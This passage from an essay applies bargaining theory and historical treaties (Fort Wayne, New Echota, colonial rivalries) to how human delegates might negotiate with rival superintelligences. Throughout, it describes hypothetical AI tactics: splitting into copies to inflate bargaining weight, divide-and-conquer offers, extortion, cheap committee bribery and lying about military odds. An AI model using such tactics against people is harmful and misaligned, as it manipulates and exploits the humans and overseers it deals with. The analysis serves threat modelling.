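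Most real bargains would need more than one delegate but not all of them. Suppose there are ten delegates and R needs any k of them. R is equally likely to join in any of eleven positions, and it completes the deal if at least k delegates have joined before it. That is true in 11 − k of the positions, so R's Shapley value is (11 − k)/11 and the delegates' combined value is k/11.

| Delegates R needs, out of ten | Human share if separate (Shapley) | Human share if separate (core) | Human share if merged (equal split) |
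|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 55% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | anything from 0% to 100% | 50% |

Under the Shapley value, separate delegates do better than a single representative whenever R needs more than half of them, but under the core, one spare delegate is enough to leave them all with nothing. The two theories are furthest apart when R needs nine delegates out of ten, and the difference depends on how well R can exploit the spare one. The core assumes that every subgroup can meet, compare offers and sign any agreement it likes. Human diplomats rarely have time for that, but AIs that talk very fast might come much closer, which makes the core's pessimistic answer harder to dismiss for them.

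### Whether a larger group counts for more

The joint-bargaining paradox depends on a group of two having no more bargaining power than a group of one. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, drop this assumption. They show that under consistency and a few other conditions, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent α, which can be zero or positive.

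When R needs both delegates and they merge, the human side therefore gets 2^α/(2^α + 1). If α is 0, size makes no difference and the human share is 1/2, as in the paradox. If α is 1, the share is 2/3, the same as A and B would get separately. If α is 2, the share is 4/5, so merging raises it. The conditions don't determine α, so they don't settle whether the delegates should merge.

Changing who gets to make proposals can have the same effect as an α of 1. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes a negotiation in which each group picks a member at random to draft a proposal, and the other members vote on it. Once every group has an approved draft, a lottery chooses one to put to the other groups. If any of them rejects it, either the process starts again or the group that proposed it drops out. In an earlier version of these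 rules, every group had the same chance in the lottery, so people lost influence by joining a large group. Vidal-Puga makes each group's chance proportional to its size, so its members keep their "right to talk".

Vidal-Puga tests the change on an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two people bargain with a third. Each of the two can produce 1 alone. Together they can produce 2.5 if they have full information about each other, but only 2 if they don't, because then neither has a reason to be honest. Under a standard solution, bargaining as one raises the payoff for each of the two from 39/32 to 40/32 with full information, but lowers it from 109/96 to 108/96 without it. Under Vidal-Puga's rules, bargaining as one is beneficial in both cases, and the payoff without full information rises to 112/96.

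Segal's condition explains why information matters under the standard solution. The third person's presence lowers the pair's complementarity from 1/2 to 1/8 when the pair is fully informed, and raises it from 0 to 1/8 when it isn't. Human delegates that can't verify each other's claims would resemble the uninformed pair, and would have less to gain from merging than delegates that already work well together.

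In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) proves that under these rules the paradox disappears in every convex game, where a party never contributes less by joining a larger group. This covers the example where R needs both delegates. The example where R needs only one delegate isn't convex, but merging already increases the delegates' combined share there.

Strangely, the same rules let a party raise its side's share by bringing a companion who contributes nothing, and the 2005 version accepts this. Suppose two parties need each other and get 1/2 each. If one brings such a companion, its side has two of the three members and its share rises to 2/3, of which the companion gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga compares this to someone who can't agree to a deal without checking with a spouse, which can be an advantage because the other party has to convince both of them. A delegate whose deals need approval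 at home might have the same advantage. But a superintelligence could bring far more companions than a person could, for example by making a million copies of itself.

### Counting heads or counting strength

If every delegate had to agree and each got an equal share, both sides would gain by adding delegates. With n human delegates and m copies of the rival, the human side would get n/(n + m). Both sides would keep adding delegates until something stopped them, probably a lack of computing power, which copies need to run. The shares would then end up reflecting who owned more computing power.

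Computer scientists call a similar trick in weighted voting false-name manipulation. Suppose two parties have two votes each, and the Shapley value measures their power. If a decision takes all four votes, each party has half the power. If one of them now pretends to be two parties with one vote each, its two halves together have 2/3 of the power. But if the decision takes only three votes, the same trick cuts its power from 1/2 to 1/3, because the other party needs only one of the halves. These are the same numbers as for A and B, for the same reason.

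Rivals could try to prevent this by ignoring copies and counting only parties with different goals. Human delegates would do well under that rule because they want different things. But a superintelligence could give each copy a trivially different goal. I can't think of a rule that counts every human faction and reliably excludes these copies. A rival strong enough to insist on a different rule would also have no obvious reason to accept such a rule.

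Strength is much harder to fake. In a pure values handshake, the weights reflect what each side could expect from a war. An AI with a 60% chance of winning doesn't become more dangerous by calling itself two AIs with a 30% chance each, and humanity doesn't become more dangerous by splitting its representation among more delegates.

The number of representatives could still affect how the parties divide what they save by not fighting. In the earlier war over 100 units, with humans in place of the thumbtack AI, a single representative gets 42, which is the 32 that war is worth to humans plus half of the 20 that peace saves. Two delegates who would still fight on the same side would each get 16 from a war. If the deal needs both of them, the Nash solution splits the 20 three ways, and the human side gets about 45. Adding more delegates brings the human share closer to 52 but never above it,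 because the rival won't accept less than the 48 that war is worth to it. The joint-bargaining paradox therefore changes the human share by at most 10 units in this war, and by less in a war that destroys less.

Pooling strength could easily matter more. Suppose A and B would each have a 10% chance of beating the rival alone, but a 40% chance if they combined their computing power and research to build one better AI. Merging would then raise what they could expect from a war, so the rival would have to offer more to avoid one. Separate delegates could match this only if they trusted each other enough to share their best models and plans.

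A merged side may also bargain more boldly. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider a merger between two cable television companies that each deal with a different broadcaster in a separate market. The merged company can gain under certain conditions. When it bargains with one broadcaster, its expected deal with the other gives it a better fallback. Its two owners also share the risk that talks will fail, so each can take a harder line. A representative of humanity that negotiated with several rivals on separate matters might benefit in both ways. The argument is weaker if the talks are linked, or if one failure would kill everyone, because that would leave no fallback and no way to spread the risk.

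Size can also be a disadvantage when there are several rivals. Inderst and Montez (2019), in *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*, study buyers who can move their orders to other sellers if talks with one seller fail. A seller loses more if it fails to reach a deal with a large buyer, but the large buyer also loses more, because its orders are hard to place elsewhere when every seller's costs rise with output. They find that a large buyer pays more per unit than a small one if buyers are weak enough in the individual negotiations, and less if they aren't. Humans might well be weak in negotiations with superintelligences. Models based on the Shapley value predict the opposite, so this result is only a reason to doubt that size always helps.

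Speaking with one voice may also lead a group to bargain too hard. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group whose members disagree about what they want and don't know how stubborn the other side is. In the model, every member favours more aggressive offers than it would make alone, because the response reveals how far the other side can be pushed and so reduces disagreement within the group. These offers also make the talks more likely to fail, and humanity might not survive a failure.

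### Which case superintelligence bargaining resembles

A rival's bargaining position depends on what it wants from humans. If it wants somewhere to run, one willing host may be enough. In the 2026 scenario where three AIs divide space, Agent-4 approached so many governments that no single refusal could have stopped it, and it gave up little by offering them help. This resembles the case where R needs only one delegate. A single representative with real control over every country's datacentres would have been in a much better position than the separate governments were. The same is true when an AI is locked in a box and any one of several keepers could release it.

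A lasting peace is closer to the case where R needs everyone. The treaty works only if nobody builds a better AI, so any country with enough chips and skill could ruin it by staying out. That gives those countries a veto, but there would be only a few of them. Even if a small country without advanced AI sent a delegate to the talks, the others could go ahead without its agreement. In the paradox, bargaining separately helps because each party has a veto, so adding delegates who can't block anything wouldn't help unless rivals gave weight to the number of delegates.

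Physical inputs can create vetoes too. Today's most advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and mostly on Taiwanese factories, so a rival that wanted more of them would need cooperation from both places. It would therefore have a strong reason to design chips that don't need the Dutch machines, or help another country build factories, before it opened negotiations. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding substitutes, and each one would move the bargain closer to the case where it needs only one delegate. Eventually it might need none, and then humans would get nothing for their cooperation, however many representatives they sent.

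On balance, the paradox seems a weak reason to send separate delegates. It helps only if several humans hold vetoes that the rival can't get around, and when the bargain is based on strength, it affects only the division of what peace saves. But if the rival can do without one of the delegates, the humans could lose almost the full value of what they had to sell. The case for staying separate is strongest early on, while rivals still depend on several human groups. A delegate with a real veto would do well to use it before the rival finds another supplier.

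## How could rivals exploit divisions among human delegates?

A rival facing several human delegates can choose whom to approach, in what order, and what each learns about the others. Economists have studied these choices in takeover bids, supply contracts and committee votes, though none of the results below was derived for AIs.

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) describes three ways for an outsider to stop others from cooperating: sabotaging their communications, paying some of them, or penalising them. A superintelligence might be good at all three, but payments are the most worrying because they can work on delegates who are honest, well informed and free to talk to each other.

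### Separate deals that punish refusal

Suppose three human delegates, A, B and C, each control some computing power that a rival wants. If nobody signs a deal with the rival, each delegate gets 10. A delegate that refuses gets 6 if one of the others has signed, and 1 if both have, because every signature makes the rival stronger and leaves fewer humans to resist it. A delegate that signs gets only what the rival pays it. Each signature is worth 7 to the rival.

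If the three delegates acted as one, there would be no deal, because their signatures are worth 21 to the rival and they would want at least 30. The rival wouldn't gain from getting one signature alone either, since it would have to give 10 for something worth 7.

But suppose the rival publicly offers A slightly more than 10, B slightly more than 6 and C slightly more than 1.

- A can't get more than 10 by refusing, whatever the others do, so A signs.
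- B can see that A will sign. Refusing would get B 6 at most, so B signs too.
- C can see that both of the others will sign, which leaves it with 1 if it refuses, so C signs.

The rival pays about 17 for signatures worth 21. It loses 3 on A but more than makes up for it on B and C. The delegates end up with 17 instead of 30, although none of them was tricked or made a mistake. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, shows that for a large class of such problems, an outsider that has to assume the parties will respond unfavorably can do no better than to rank them and win them over one by one like this.

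The rival can pay less if it makes its offers in turn and each delegate gets only one. If A refused, the rival would give up, because B and C would then cost it 10 and 6, or 16 in total, and their signatures are worth only 14. So it still has to pay A 10. But once A has signed, B can't protect itself by refusing, because the rival would go on to C, who would sign for 6, and B would be left with 1. B therefore accepts slightly more than 1, and so does C. The rival pays about 12 in total.

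Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, find the same pattern in a more general model. The outsider first makes good offers to several parties at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with much worse offers, close to the least that refusing could ever be worth. The model explicitly rules out coordination failure among the parties. If the outsider can return to parties that refused, they can hold out for a while, but they eventually have to give in and always end up worse off than if they had all stayed free. Ray, in *Principal-Agent Relationships*, calls the outsider's arrival an "invasion" that the parties cannot resist.

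The price falls further if each delegate expects the others to sign. Refusing is then worth 1 to each of them, so the rival can get all three to sign for about 3 in total. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) mostly studies this outcome, assuming that the parties settle on whichever stable set of responses best suits the party making the offers. This outcome is less robust than the others, because if the three delegates expected each other to refuse, they would turn down these offers and keep 10 each.

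| How the rival makes its offers | What it pays A, B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|
| To a united human side | 10, 10, 10 | 30 (so no deal) |
| Publicly, all at once | 10, 6, 1 | 17 |
| In turn, one offer each | 10, 1, 1 | 12 |
| All at once, when each expects the others to sign | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

A rival may need only some of the human delegates to sign a deal with it. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley 1991) considers a monopoly with 100 customers, whose potential competitor needs at least 15 of them to be viable. If the monopoly gets 86 customers to promise not to buy from anyone else, the competitor never enters the market. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, since there will be no competitor either way. Similarly, if it took the pooled computing power of 15 countries to build an AI that could match the rival, the rival could prevent this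 by getting all but 14 countries to promise not to take part.

### From buying signatures to extortion

The rival can do even better if its deal with each delegate can depend on how the others respond. Segal shows that its best plan is then to pick the outcome with the largest total value and threaten any delegate who refuses it with the harshest punishment available.

In the example, the total is largest when nobody signs. The harshest punishment for a delegate is for the other two to sign, which leaves it with 1. The rival can therefore extort almost 9 from each delegate in return for leaving all three alone. It collects almost 27 and provides nothing, while the delegates keep about 1 each.

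If A refused to pay, the rival might have to spend 16 on B and C for signatures worth 14 to carry out its threat. The threat therefore works only if the delegates believe the rival would follow through even at a loss. The verifiable commitments that could help superintelligences avoid war would also make this kind of threat believable.

Having many delegates would offer some protection. Segal finds that such schemes weaken when there are very many parties and each party's answer has a small chance of going astray, because no single answer then makes much difference to the outcome.

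### What has to be true for this to work

For a rival to exploit divisions among human delegates by offering them separate deals, refusing has to become worse for each delegate as others sign. That seems likely when the rival is buying computing power, weapons or a place to run. In the 2026 scenario, each government that hosted Agent-4 made the world more dangerous for those that didn't.

This kind of exploitation is less likely when the deal is a treaty that also makes outsiders safer. Suppose refusing is worth 10 to each delegate if nobody else signs and 15 if both of the others sign. To get all three signatures, the rival has to pay each delegate 15, or 45 in total, when a united side would have settled for 30. Separate delegates can therefore gain more than a united side, but they can also lose the deal. If the treaty were worth 40 to the rival, a united side could have agreed on a price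 between 30 and 40, while separate delegates would get no treaty. Segal gives the example of shareholders who refuse to sell to a buyer who would run their company better, because each would rather keep their shares and benefit from the improvement.

The delegates also have to believe that the rival will keep its promises. Once all three have signed, they may have no way to punish it for breaking its word, so a sensible delegate would want to receive the promised benefit before signing. A rival that could offer only shares of distant galaxies would have trouble doing this, but one that could immediately hand over a cure for cancer or a missile defence system might not.

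The tactic also depends on the delegates being unable to make a binding pact. A gains almost nothing by signing for slightly more than 10, while its signature leaves the other two worse off by a combined 13. If they could hold A to an agreement, they could easily compensate it for refusing to sign.

The rival may also need its offers to be public, because an expensive deal with A is only worth making if B and C can see it. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't be part of a stable outcome if the offers are secret and nobody who receives an unexpected offer changes their view of what the others were offered. Suppose everyone expects the 10-6-1 offers to succeed. The rival could then secretly offer A only slightly more than 1, and A would accept because it believes the others are about to sign. The 10-6-1 offers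 are therefore unstable, and the only stable outcomes left are that everyone signs for about 3 or that nobody signs. If nobody signs, the rival has no profitable way to change that.

Human delegates might therefore be safer if a rival could not prove to one of them what it had agreed with another, so transparency might put them at risk. But a superintelligent rival may soon be able to prove its agreements, since it could show B the contract that A had signed.

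In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested some of these ideas in a laboratory, with people playing a seller that tries to lock in its buyers, as in the monopoly example. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, it was less likely to succeed if the buyers could communicate. When the buyers could communicate, the seller was more likely to succeed if it could offer them different terms. In an earlier version, Landeo and Spier (2008) also found that secret offers reduced the seller's power to lock in buyers profitably.

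Both results about communication make sense in the 10-6-1 example. Delegates who can talk will agree to refuse any uniform offer below 10, so the rival can't rely on them failing to coordinate and has to offer one of them more. Talking doesn't change A's incentive to accept that better offer. The experiment involved ordinary people and small stakes, so it can't show how AI delegates would behave. But it is a reason to doubt that a hotline between human delegates would be enough without some rule against unequal offers.

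### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Each payment in these examples went to the side that a delegate represents, not to the delegate. A rival could also pay the people who give a delegate its instructions, and assigning this job to a committee may not prevent this. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can get the decision it wants from a committee at no cost if it can offer more for a vote that decides the outcome than for one that doesn't.

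Suppose a committee of three decides by majority vote whether to accept a deal that would cost each member 10. The rival promises each member 11 for a yes vote that decides the outcome and one cent for a yes vote that makes no difference.

- If the other two members split, your vote is decisive. A yes costs you 10 and earns you 11, so you should vote yes.
- If the other two agree with each other, your vote changes nothing. A yes earns you a cent, so you should still vote yes.

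Every member votes yes and the deal passes 3–0. The rival pays three cents in total, and the members lose 30. The offer of the large payment secures their votes, but nobody receives it because no single vote was decisive. Dal Bó contrasts this with the natural guess that bribing a group should take more money than bribing one person.

This is a serious problem for a single representative. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of 10 to 20 people directs the one aligned superintelligence. A rival that couldn't deceive or tempt that AI might try the committee instead. In these stylised examples, the rival pays three cents for a decision that binds all of humanity, compared with 12 or 17 cents for three separate delegates. Several delegates would not be much safer if a committee directed each one, since the rival could buy every committee at the same low price.

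Requiring a unanimous vote would help. Each member's vote would be decisive if the other two had voted yes, so the rival would have to pay each of the three more than 10. But any member could then block a good deal. Making members personally answerable for their votes would also help. If each member lost 2 in reputation or legal penalties by voting for a harmful deal, the rival would need to pay at least 6 in total. Secret ballots would stop the rival from checking who had earned a payment, though a superintelligence might be able to work out how members had voted. Secret ballots would also stop the public from knowing whom to blame.

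The trick needs a rival that can make believable promises about decisive votes, but ordinary bribes can also be surprisingly cheap. *Buying voters* (2024) includes a case with three members and majority rule, in which each member's loss from a yes decision is a private number between 0 and 1. A member weighs the bribe against that loss multiplied by the chance that their vote matters. If every loss in this range is equally likely and members with losses below v accept the bribe, the chance that the other two split is 2v(1 − v). The member who is just willing to accept therefore needs a bribe of

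v × 2v(1 − v).

This peaks at 8/27, or about 0.30, when v = 2/3. A bribe slightly above that wins over all three members, whatever they expect the others to do, at a total cost of about 0.89. If the briber approached only two members and the third was sure to vote no, each would know that their vote mattered whenever the other accepted, so the briber would have to pay each of them 1, or 2 in total, to be certain of both votes. Bribing more people is cheaper because each of them feels less responsible. When all bribes are equal and members vote at the same time, *Buying voters* finds that the cheapest way to be sure of winning is always to bribe at least 50% more members than the number of votes needed.

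### Whom to approach first

A rival that negotiates with delegates one at a time has to decide whom to approach first. Münster and Reisinger (2026) study this choice in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, using two parties who differ only in bargaining strength. They measure strength by how often a party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer rather than responding to one.

Suppose the strong delegate makes the offer 80% of the time when it deals with the rival, and the weak delegate makes it 40% of the time. The rival is selling a technology that is worth 10 to a delegate if the other delegate doesn't have it, but only 4 to each if both do, perhaps because they would mainly use it to compete with each other. A delegate that doesn't buy gets nothing, whatever the other does.

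The rival has a better fallback if it starts with the strong delegate. If those talks fail, it can sell to the weak delegate alone, where it would make the offer 60% of the time and earn 6 on average. If it starts with the weak delegate, its fallback is to sell to the strong one alone, where it would earn only 2 on average. In both cases, the rival ends up selling to both delegates, for a total value of 8, but its average share is 6.08 if it starts with the strong delegate and 3.68 if it starts with the weak one. Starting with the strong delegate therefore reduces the two human delegates' combined share from 4.32 to 1.92.

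The best order can reverse if each deal makes the other more valuable. If the technology were worth 16 to each delegate when both had it, because they could share what they learned, the rival would get 12.32 on average by starting with the weak delegate and 9.92 by starting with the strong one. This fits the common advice to get the easy parties on board first. However, when the parties also negotiate over quantities, Münster and Reisinger find that this advice holds if the deals add only a little to each other's value, but either order can be best if they add more.

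A rival could run many copies of itself and talk to every delegate at once, but it may not do better that way. Münster and Reisinger find that it does at least as well by talking to the strong delegate first when each deal makes the other less valuable and the rival's own costs in one deal don't depend on the other. Their main results assume that a delegate who doesn't sign is unaffected by the other's deal, though they extend them to cases where the effect is not too large. In the 10-6-1 example, a delegate who doesn't sign is affected, so the results don't directly show the order in which a rival should make those offers.

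The order matters when the delegates are unequal, as they could easily be if humanity's computing power and researchers were split among them. Even similar organisations can differ greatly in bargaining skill. Münster and Reisinger cite Grennan's research on medical devices, in which hospitals' bargaining ability accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the prices they paid.

The same example gives some idea of how much strength matters compared with unity. When the deals hurt each other, a single representative would buy the technology once, for a total value of 10. If it were only as strong as the weak delegate, it would get 4 on average, about twice what the two separate delegates get when the rival starts with the strong one. If it were as strong as the strong delegate, it would get 8. When the deals help each other, a single representative would get 12.8 with the weak delegate's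 strength and 25.6 with the strong delegate's, compared with 19.68 for separate delegates if the rival uses its preferred order. Merging is therefore better in both cases if humans keep their best negotiator, but it could be a mistake if a political compromise left them with their worst.

### Delegates tougher than the people they serve

Rivals can also benefit from divisions they did not create. A principal can often get more by appointing a delegate tougher than itself, but when several principals do this, a deal becomes less likely.

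Suppose a rival and two human delegates, A and B, have 100 to divide, and all three must agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them about 33. Now suppose A's principal builds A to act as if walking away were worth 30, although it is really worth nothing. The solution then gives A 30 first and splits the remaining 70 equally, so A gets about 53, while B and the rival get about 23 each. A's extra 20 comes equally from B and the rival.

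B's principal has the same incentive. If both delegates act this way and the rival doesn't, they get about 43 each and the rival gets 13, which favors the human side. But the rival can do the same, and if the three demands add up to more than 100, there is no deal. Each party wants the others to soften their positions first.

A's principal also has too little reason to worry about this danger. Suppose a tougher delegate for A creates a 20% chance that the talks collapse and everyone gets nothing. A's average result still rises from 33 to about 43, but B's falls from 33 to 19, and the human total falls from 67 to 61. A's principal accepts the risk because B bears part of the loss, whereas a principal that cared equally about both groups would reject it.

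A single representative would remove the contest between A and B. Its makers could still make it too tough towards the rival, but they would at least have a reason to consider how failure would harm everyone it represented.

Toughness only helps a delegate if the other parties can see it and believe it is permanent. A human ambassador with strict instructions can always ask their government for new ones. An AI might be able to show that nobody can change its instructions in time, which would make toughness more tempting for AI delegates than for human ones. Unchangeable instructions would also make the delegates harder to correct if their principals had misjudged the situation. An AI built to care less about disaster than its principals do is, to that extent, deliberately misaligned with them.

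### Rivals are divided too

All of these tactics are easier for a rival that has no competitors. Suppose there are two rivals in the 10-6-1 example, and a signature is worth 7 to either of them. One rival pays A slightly more than 10 and plans to make up the loss on B and C. But once A has signed, the other rival can also bid for B and C, which pushes the price of each signature up to about 7, so the first rival never makes up its loss. If it expects this, it has no reason to pay A 10, and the delegates keep their 30.

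Humans might also persuade one rival to inform on the others. A single informer could expose a plot, and a few people with enough authority could make it a believable offer. Humans could back their offer with courts and property laws, while rivals plotting to seize power would have to rely on each other's promises. An informer might accept a modest reward if it valued each additional resource less than the last.

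Kokotajlo and others expect this to be difficult against superintelligences. Rivals could probably find ways to communicate, and people might be unwilling to offer them enough. People might also be unable to tell which accusations were true, as the human experts in the 2026 scenario were. An aligned representative would be a better judge, which is a reason to have at least one, but not obviously several.

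The rivals could agree not to bid against each other, or merge in a values handshake. The delegates would then face one buyer again. Human divisions are therefore most dangerous if rivals are better than humans at making binding agreements. If neither side can make them, each can exploit the other's divisions. A single human representative could then play rivals off against each other at least as well as separate delegates could, without the risk of being undercut by another human delegate.

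A single representative would still be a single target for deception. In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, humans had a 40% chance of winning, and their representative got 42 in the settlement. Suppose the rival convinces it that the chance is really 30%. The representative now thinks war is worth 24 to humans instead of 32, and it accepts 34. Humanity loses 8 units to one lie about military strength, nearly as much as it could lose to the joint-bargaining paradox in that war. With several delegates, the rival would have to tell each of them the same lie separately, and any of them might detect it and warn the others.

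## What happened when weaker human parties negotiated as one or as many?

The evidence so far on separate deals comes from models and one laboratory experiment. There are also historical negotiations in which a weaker side spoke through one negotiator or through several. None of them is a clean test, because the sides that negotiated together also differed from the others in size, wealth and military strength, any of which could explain the terms they got.

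### The Treaty of Fort Wayne

In September 1809, William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, bought about three million acres for the United States. The sellers in *Treaty with the Delawares, etc., 1809* are four Native nations: the Delaware, the Potawatomi, the Miami and the Eel River. Parts of the sale also depended on the Wea and the Kickapoo, who hadn't yet agreed. Each nation had its own terms:

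| Nation | Payment | Extra if the Kickapoo also sold |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | $500 a year, and recognition as co-owners of land on the White River | none |
| Potawatomi | $500 a year | none |
| Miami | $500 a year, and $500 worth of livestock in each of three years | $200 a year |
| Eel River | $250 a year | $100 a year |
| Wea | at least $300 a year, if they consented | $100 a year |
| Kickapoo | $400 a year, if they consented | |

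The four that signed also shared $5,200 worth of goods.

The livestock and the extra payments come from *Supplementary Treaty with the Miami, etc., 1809*, a side agreement Harrison made on the same day. If the Kickapoo sold, three other nations would share an extra $400 a year, the same amount the Kickapoo would get for their own land. This gave the three nations a reason to press the Kickapoo to sell. The Kickapoo agreed in a separate treaty later that year and also gave up another tract.

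Harrison also compensated one nation with something that another nation valued. The Miami had invited the Delaware, or Lenape, to live along the White River but, according to the National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Wayne*, were reluctant to give them title to the land. The treaty made the Delaware co-owners, a concession for which the United States gave up nothing.

The State of Indiana's *Treaty with the Delawares etc 1809* puts the immediate cost of the land at about a third of a cent per acre. That leaves out the later annuities of about $2,850 a year, which at 6% interest are worth a lump sum of about $47,500. With them included, the full price was closer to two cents per acre. The federal government was then selling public land to settlers for at least $2 an acre.

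Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader, was building a confederacy to stop such sales. He held that the land belonged to all the nations in common and that none could sell it without the others' consent. If the United States had accepted this, it would have needed every nation's signature instead of a few for each tract. Tecumseh understood Harrison's method. In *Speech at Vincennes*, Harrison's own record of their meeting in August 1810, Tecumseh complains to Harrison that "you take tribes aside" and advise them not to unite. In a fuller version, *Address to Governor William Henry Harrison*, he adds that the Wea consented because they were so few, and that threats from Winnemac, a Potawatomi chief friendly to the Americans, had produced the original treaty.

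Harrison replied that the nations spoke different languages and so could not be one people. He also argued that the Miami owned the land and that the Shawnee, who had come from elsewhere, had no right to interfere. These arguments served Harrison's interests, but some Native leaders had their own reasons to reject common ownership, which would have given the Shawnee a veto over land that the Miami regarded as theirs. The Miami and Delaware had already objected when Tecumseh and his brother, a religious leader known as the Prophet, settled their followers nearby. In general, when every member of a group gets a veto, those with the most to sell lose the most freedom.

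The individual nations were also divided. Chiefs from five nations spoke in Tecumseh's support at the meeting, though two of those nations, the Potawatomi and the Kickapoo, had sold land to Harrison the year before. Tecumseh wanted to take power away from the village chiefs who made such sales, and he admitted threatening to kill those who had signed at Fort Wayne. A veto has a serious drawback if enforcing it requires killing people on one's own side.

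The United States was also much stronger, which probably helped to keep the price low. Harrison told Tecumseh that it would defend its purchase "by the sword". In 1811, Harrison's army burned the confederacy's main town, and Tecumseh died two years later fighting alongside the British. A united side with a recognised veto might have faced war sooner. But war was expensive for the Americans too, and the Secretary of War had written to Harrison that the government particularly wanted peace then. The government could have paid several times two cents an acre and still spent less than on a war. Separate negotiations probably help to explain why it didn't have to, although nobody can say how much more a united side would have got.

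The treaty contained a small version of the veto that Tecumseh wanted. The Miami and the Delaware agreed that neither could dispose of the White River country without the other's consent. This is close to the arrangement that looked best in Segal's model, where each party can block the other's deals but can't sign on the other's behalf. The agreement lasted nine years, until the United States bought out both nations in separate treaties signed in the same week of October 1818.

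### The Treaty of New Echota

The Cherokee had much of what Tecumseh's confederacy lacked. By the 1830s, they had a national government with a principal chief, John Ross, and a council that could speak for the whole nation. The United States wanted their land east of the Mississippi River, and Georgia was already giving parts of it to settlers.

According to the preamble of *Treaty with the Cherokee, 1835*, Ross and four other delegates agreed in February 1835 to let the US Senate decide how much the Cherokee should get for their claims and land. The Senate decided on no more than $5 million. When American officials asked for proposals on how to use the money, the delegates refused and insisted on referring the matter to the nation in a general council, according to *Cherokee Treaty at New Echota, Georgia*.

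The American commissioner, John Schermerhorn, found other people to negotiate with. After two months of threats and inducements, between 300 and 500 men, women and children came to a meeting at New Echota in December, by Schermerhorn's count. The Cherokee population was about 17,000. Neither Ross nor any other officer of the nation took part. Twenty Cherokee signed the treaty, including Major Ridge, a prominent leader, and Elias Boudinot, a former newspaper editor. They gave up all the eastern land for $5 million and a share of the western Cherokee's territory. The *Treaty of New Echota* nevertheless presents the agreement as one with the "people of the Cherokee Nation in General Council assembled".

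Most Cherokee rejected the treaty. In February 1836, 3,352 of them signed a petition to Congress, at least six times as many people as had attended the meeting. America's Best History's *History Timeline 1830s* reproduces part of the petition. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, by one vote, according to In Time and Place's *Treaty of New Echota*. The army later forced the Cherokee west on what became known as the Trail of Tears. Access Genealogy's *Treaty of 29 December 1835* gives an estimate of around 4,000 deaths. Other Cherokee killed John Ridge, Major Ridge's son, for supporting the treaty.

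Having a single representative did not protect the nation here, because the stronger side could choose whom to recognise. The twenty signers' signatures took effect whether or not they had any authority to bind the nation.

The division doesn't seem to have lowered the price. The twenty signers got the same $5 million that the Senate had set when Ross's delegation was negotiating. But the Cherokee lost the ability to refuse or delay. Ridge's faction thought that refusal was hopeless because Georgia was taking the land anyway, and that they should get what they could while there was still an offer. They may have been right about Georgia, but the one-vote margin suggests that some senators cared whether the treaty was legitimate. Without a treaty, the Senate would have had nothing to ratify, and the Cherokee might at least have gained time.

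Humans bargaining with a rival face the danger that, after their single representative turns down a bad deal, the rival could find a faction willing to sign it. The faction's signature would be useful to the rival only if other parties honoured it or the faction controlled something the rival wanted. The faction that signed at New Echota controlled very little, but the United States was both the buyer and the judge of whether the sale was valid.

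### Playing colonisers off against each other

Tecumseh also used Britain as leverage. He told Harrison that he would rather side with the Americans in the coming war, and would do so if they gave back the land and stopped buying more without every nation's consent, but that otherwise he would join the British.

People who write about AI disagree about whether colonised peoples gained from playing rival powers off against each other, a strategy humans might try with superintelligences. Pessimists point out that the European powers fought each other constantly and still divided most of Africa between them. They agreed on rules for this at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, which no African ruler attended. The pessimists' explanation, which also underlies the story of the tribe and the two industrial nations, is that the powerful talk to each other more easily than to anyone else.

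Critics reply that colonisers mostly competed with one another and cooperated very little. The Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of their choice of allies. Pessimists ask how many of these peoples ended up better off for having sought allies.

Part of this disagreement is about which comparison to make. The Cherokee did better than the Pequot, whom English colonists and their Native allies nearly destroyed in the 1630s, but still lost their homeland under the Treaty of New Echota. But a people who already face two empires can't choose to face none, so the useful comparison is with others in the same position. By that standard, the strategy sometimes worked. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept Britain and France competing for their friendship for much of the early eighteenth century. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent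 between British Burma and French Indochina, although it had to give territory to both empires.

These examples don't clearly favour one representative or several. Siam's king could decide which power to lean towards. The Haudenosaunee league had factions that leaned towards each empire, which may have helped keep both empires interested. Both Siam and the league dealt with two outside powers that were each strong enough to worry the other. The Haudenosaunee lost most of their leverage when France gave up Canada in 1763.

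Tecumseh's confederacy was also limited by its reliance on Britain, which had its own aims. British agents supplied the confederacy with gunpowder, and Harrison's informants reported that one agent told a Miami chief to be ready but not to strike until the agent gave the signal. Britain wanted a Native war, but only when the timing suited it. At the peace talks in 1814, British negotiators first demanded a separate Native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand. The final treaty promised Native nations the lands and rights they had held in 1811, but no Native delegates took part in the talks, and Britain never enforced the promise.

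An AI that offered humans protection from another AI might treat them the same way. It would have a reason to help while the contest lasted and much less reason once it ended. The contest could also end sooner than those between empires did, if the rivals managed a values handshake.

### One Europe in the Brexit talks, many in the gas market

The European Union lets us compare the same countries acting together and separately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates trade agreements for all member countries. But for many years, companies in each country signed their own gas contracts with Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter.

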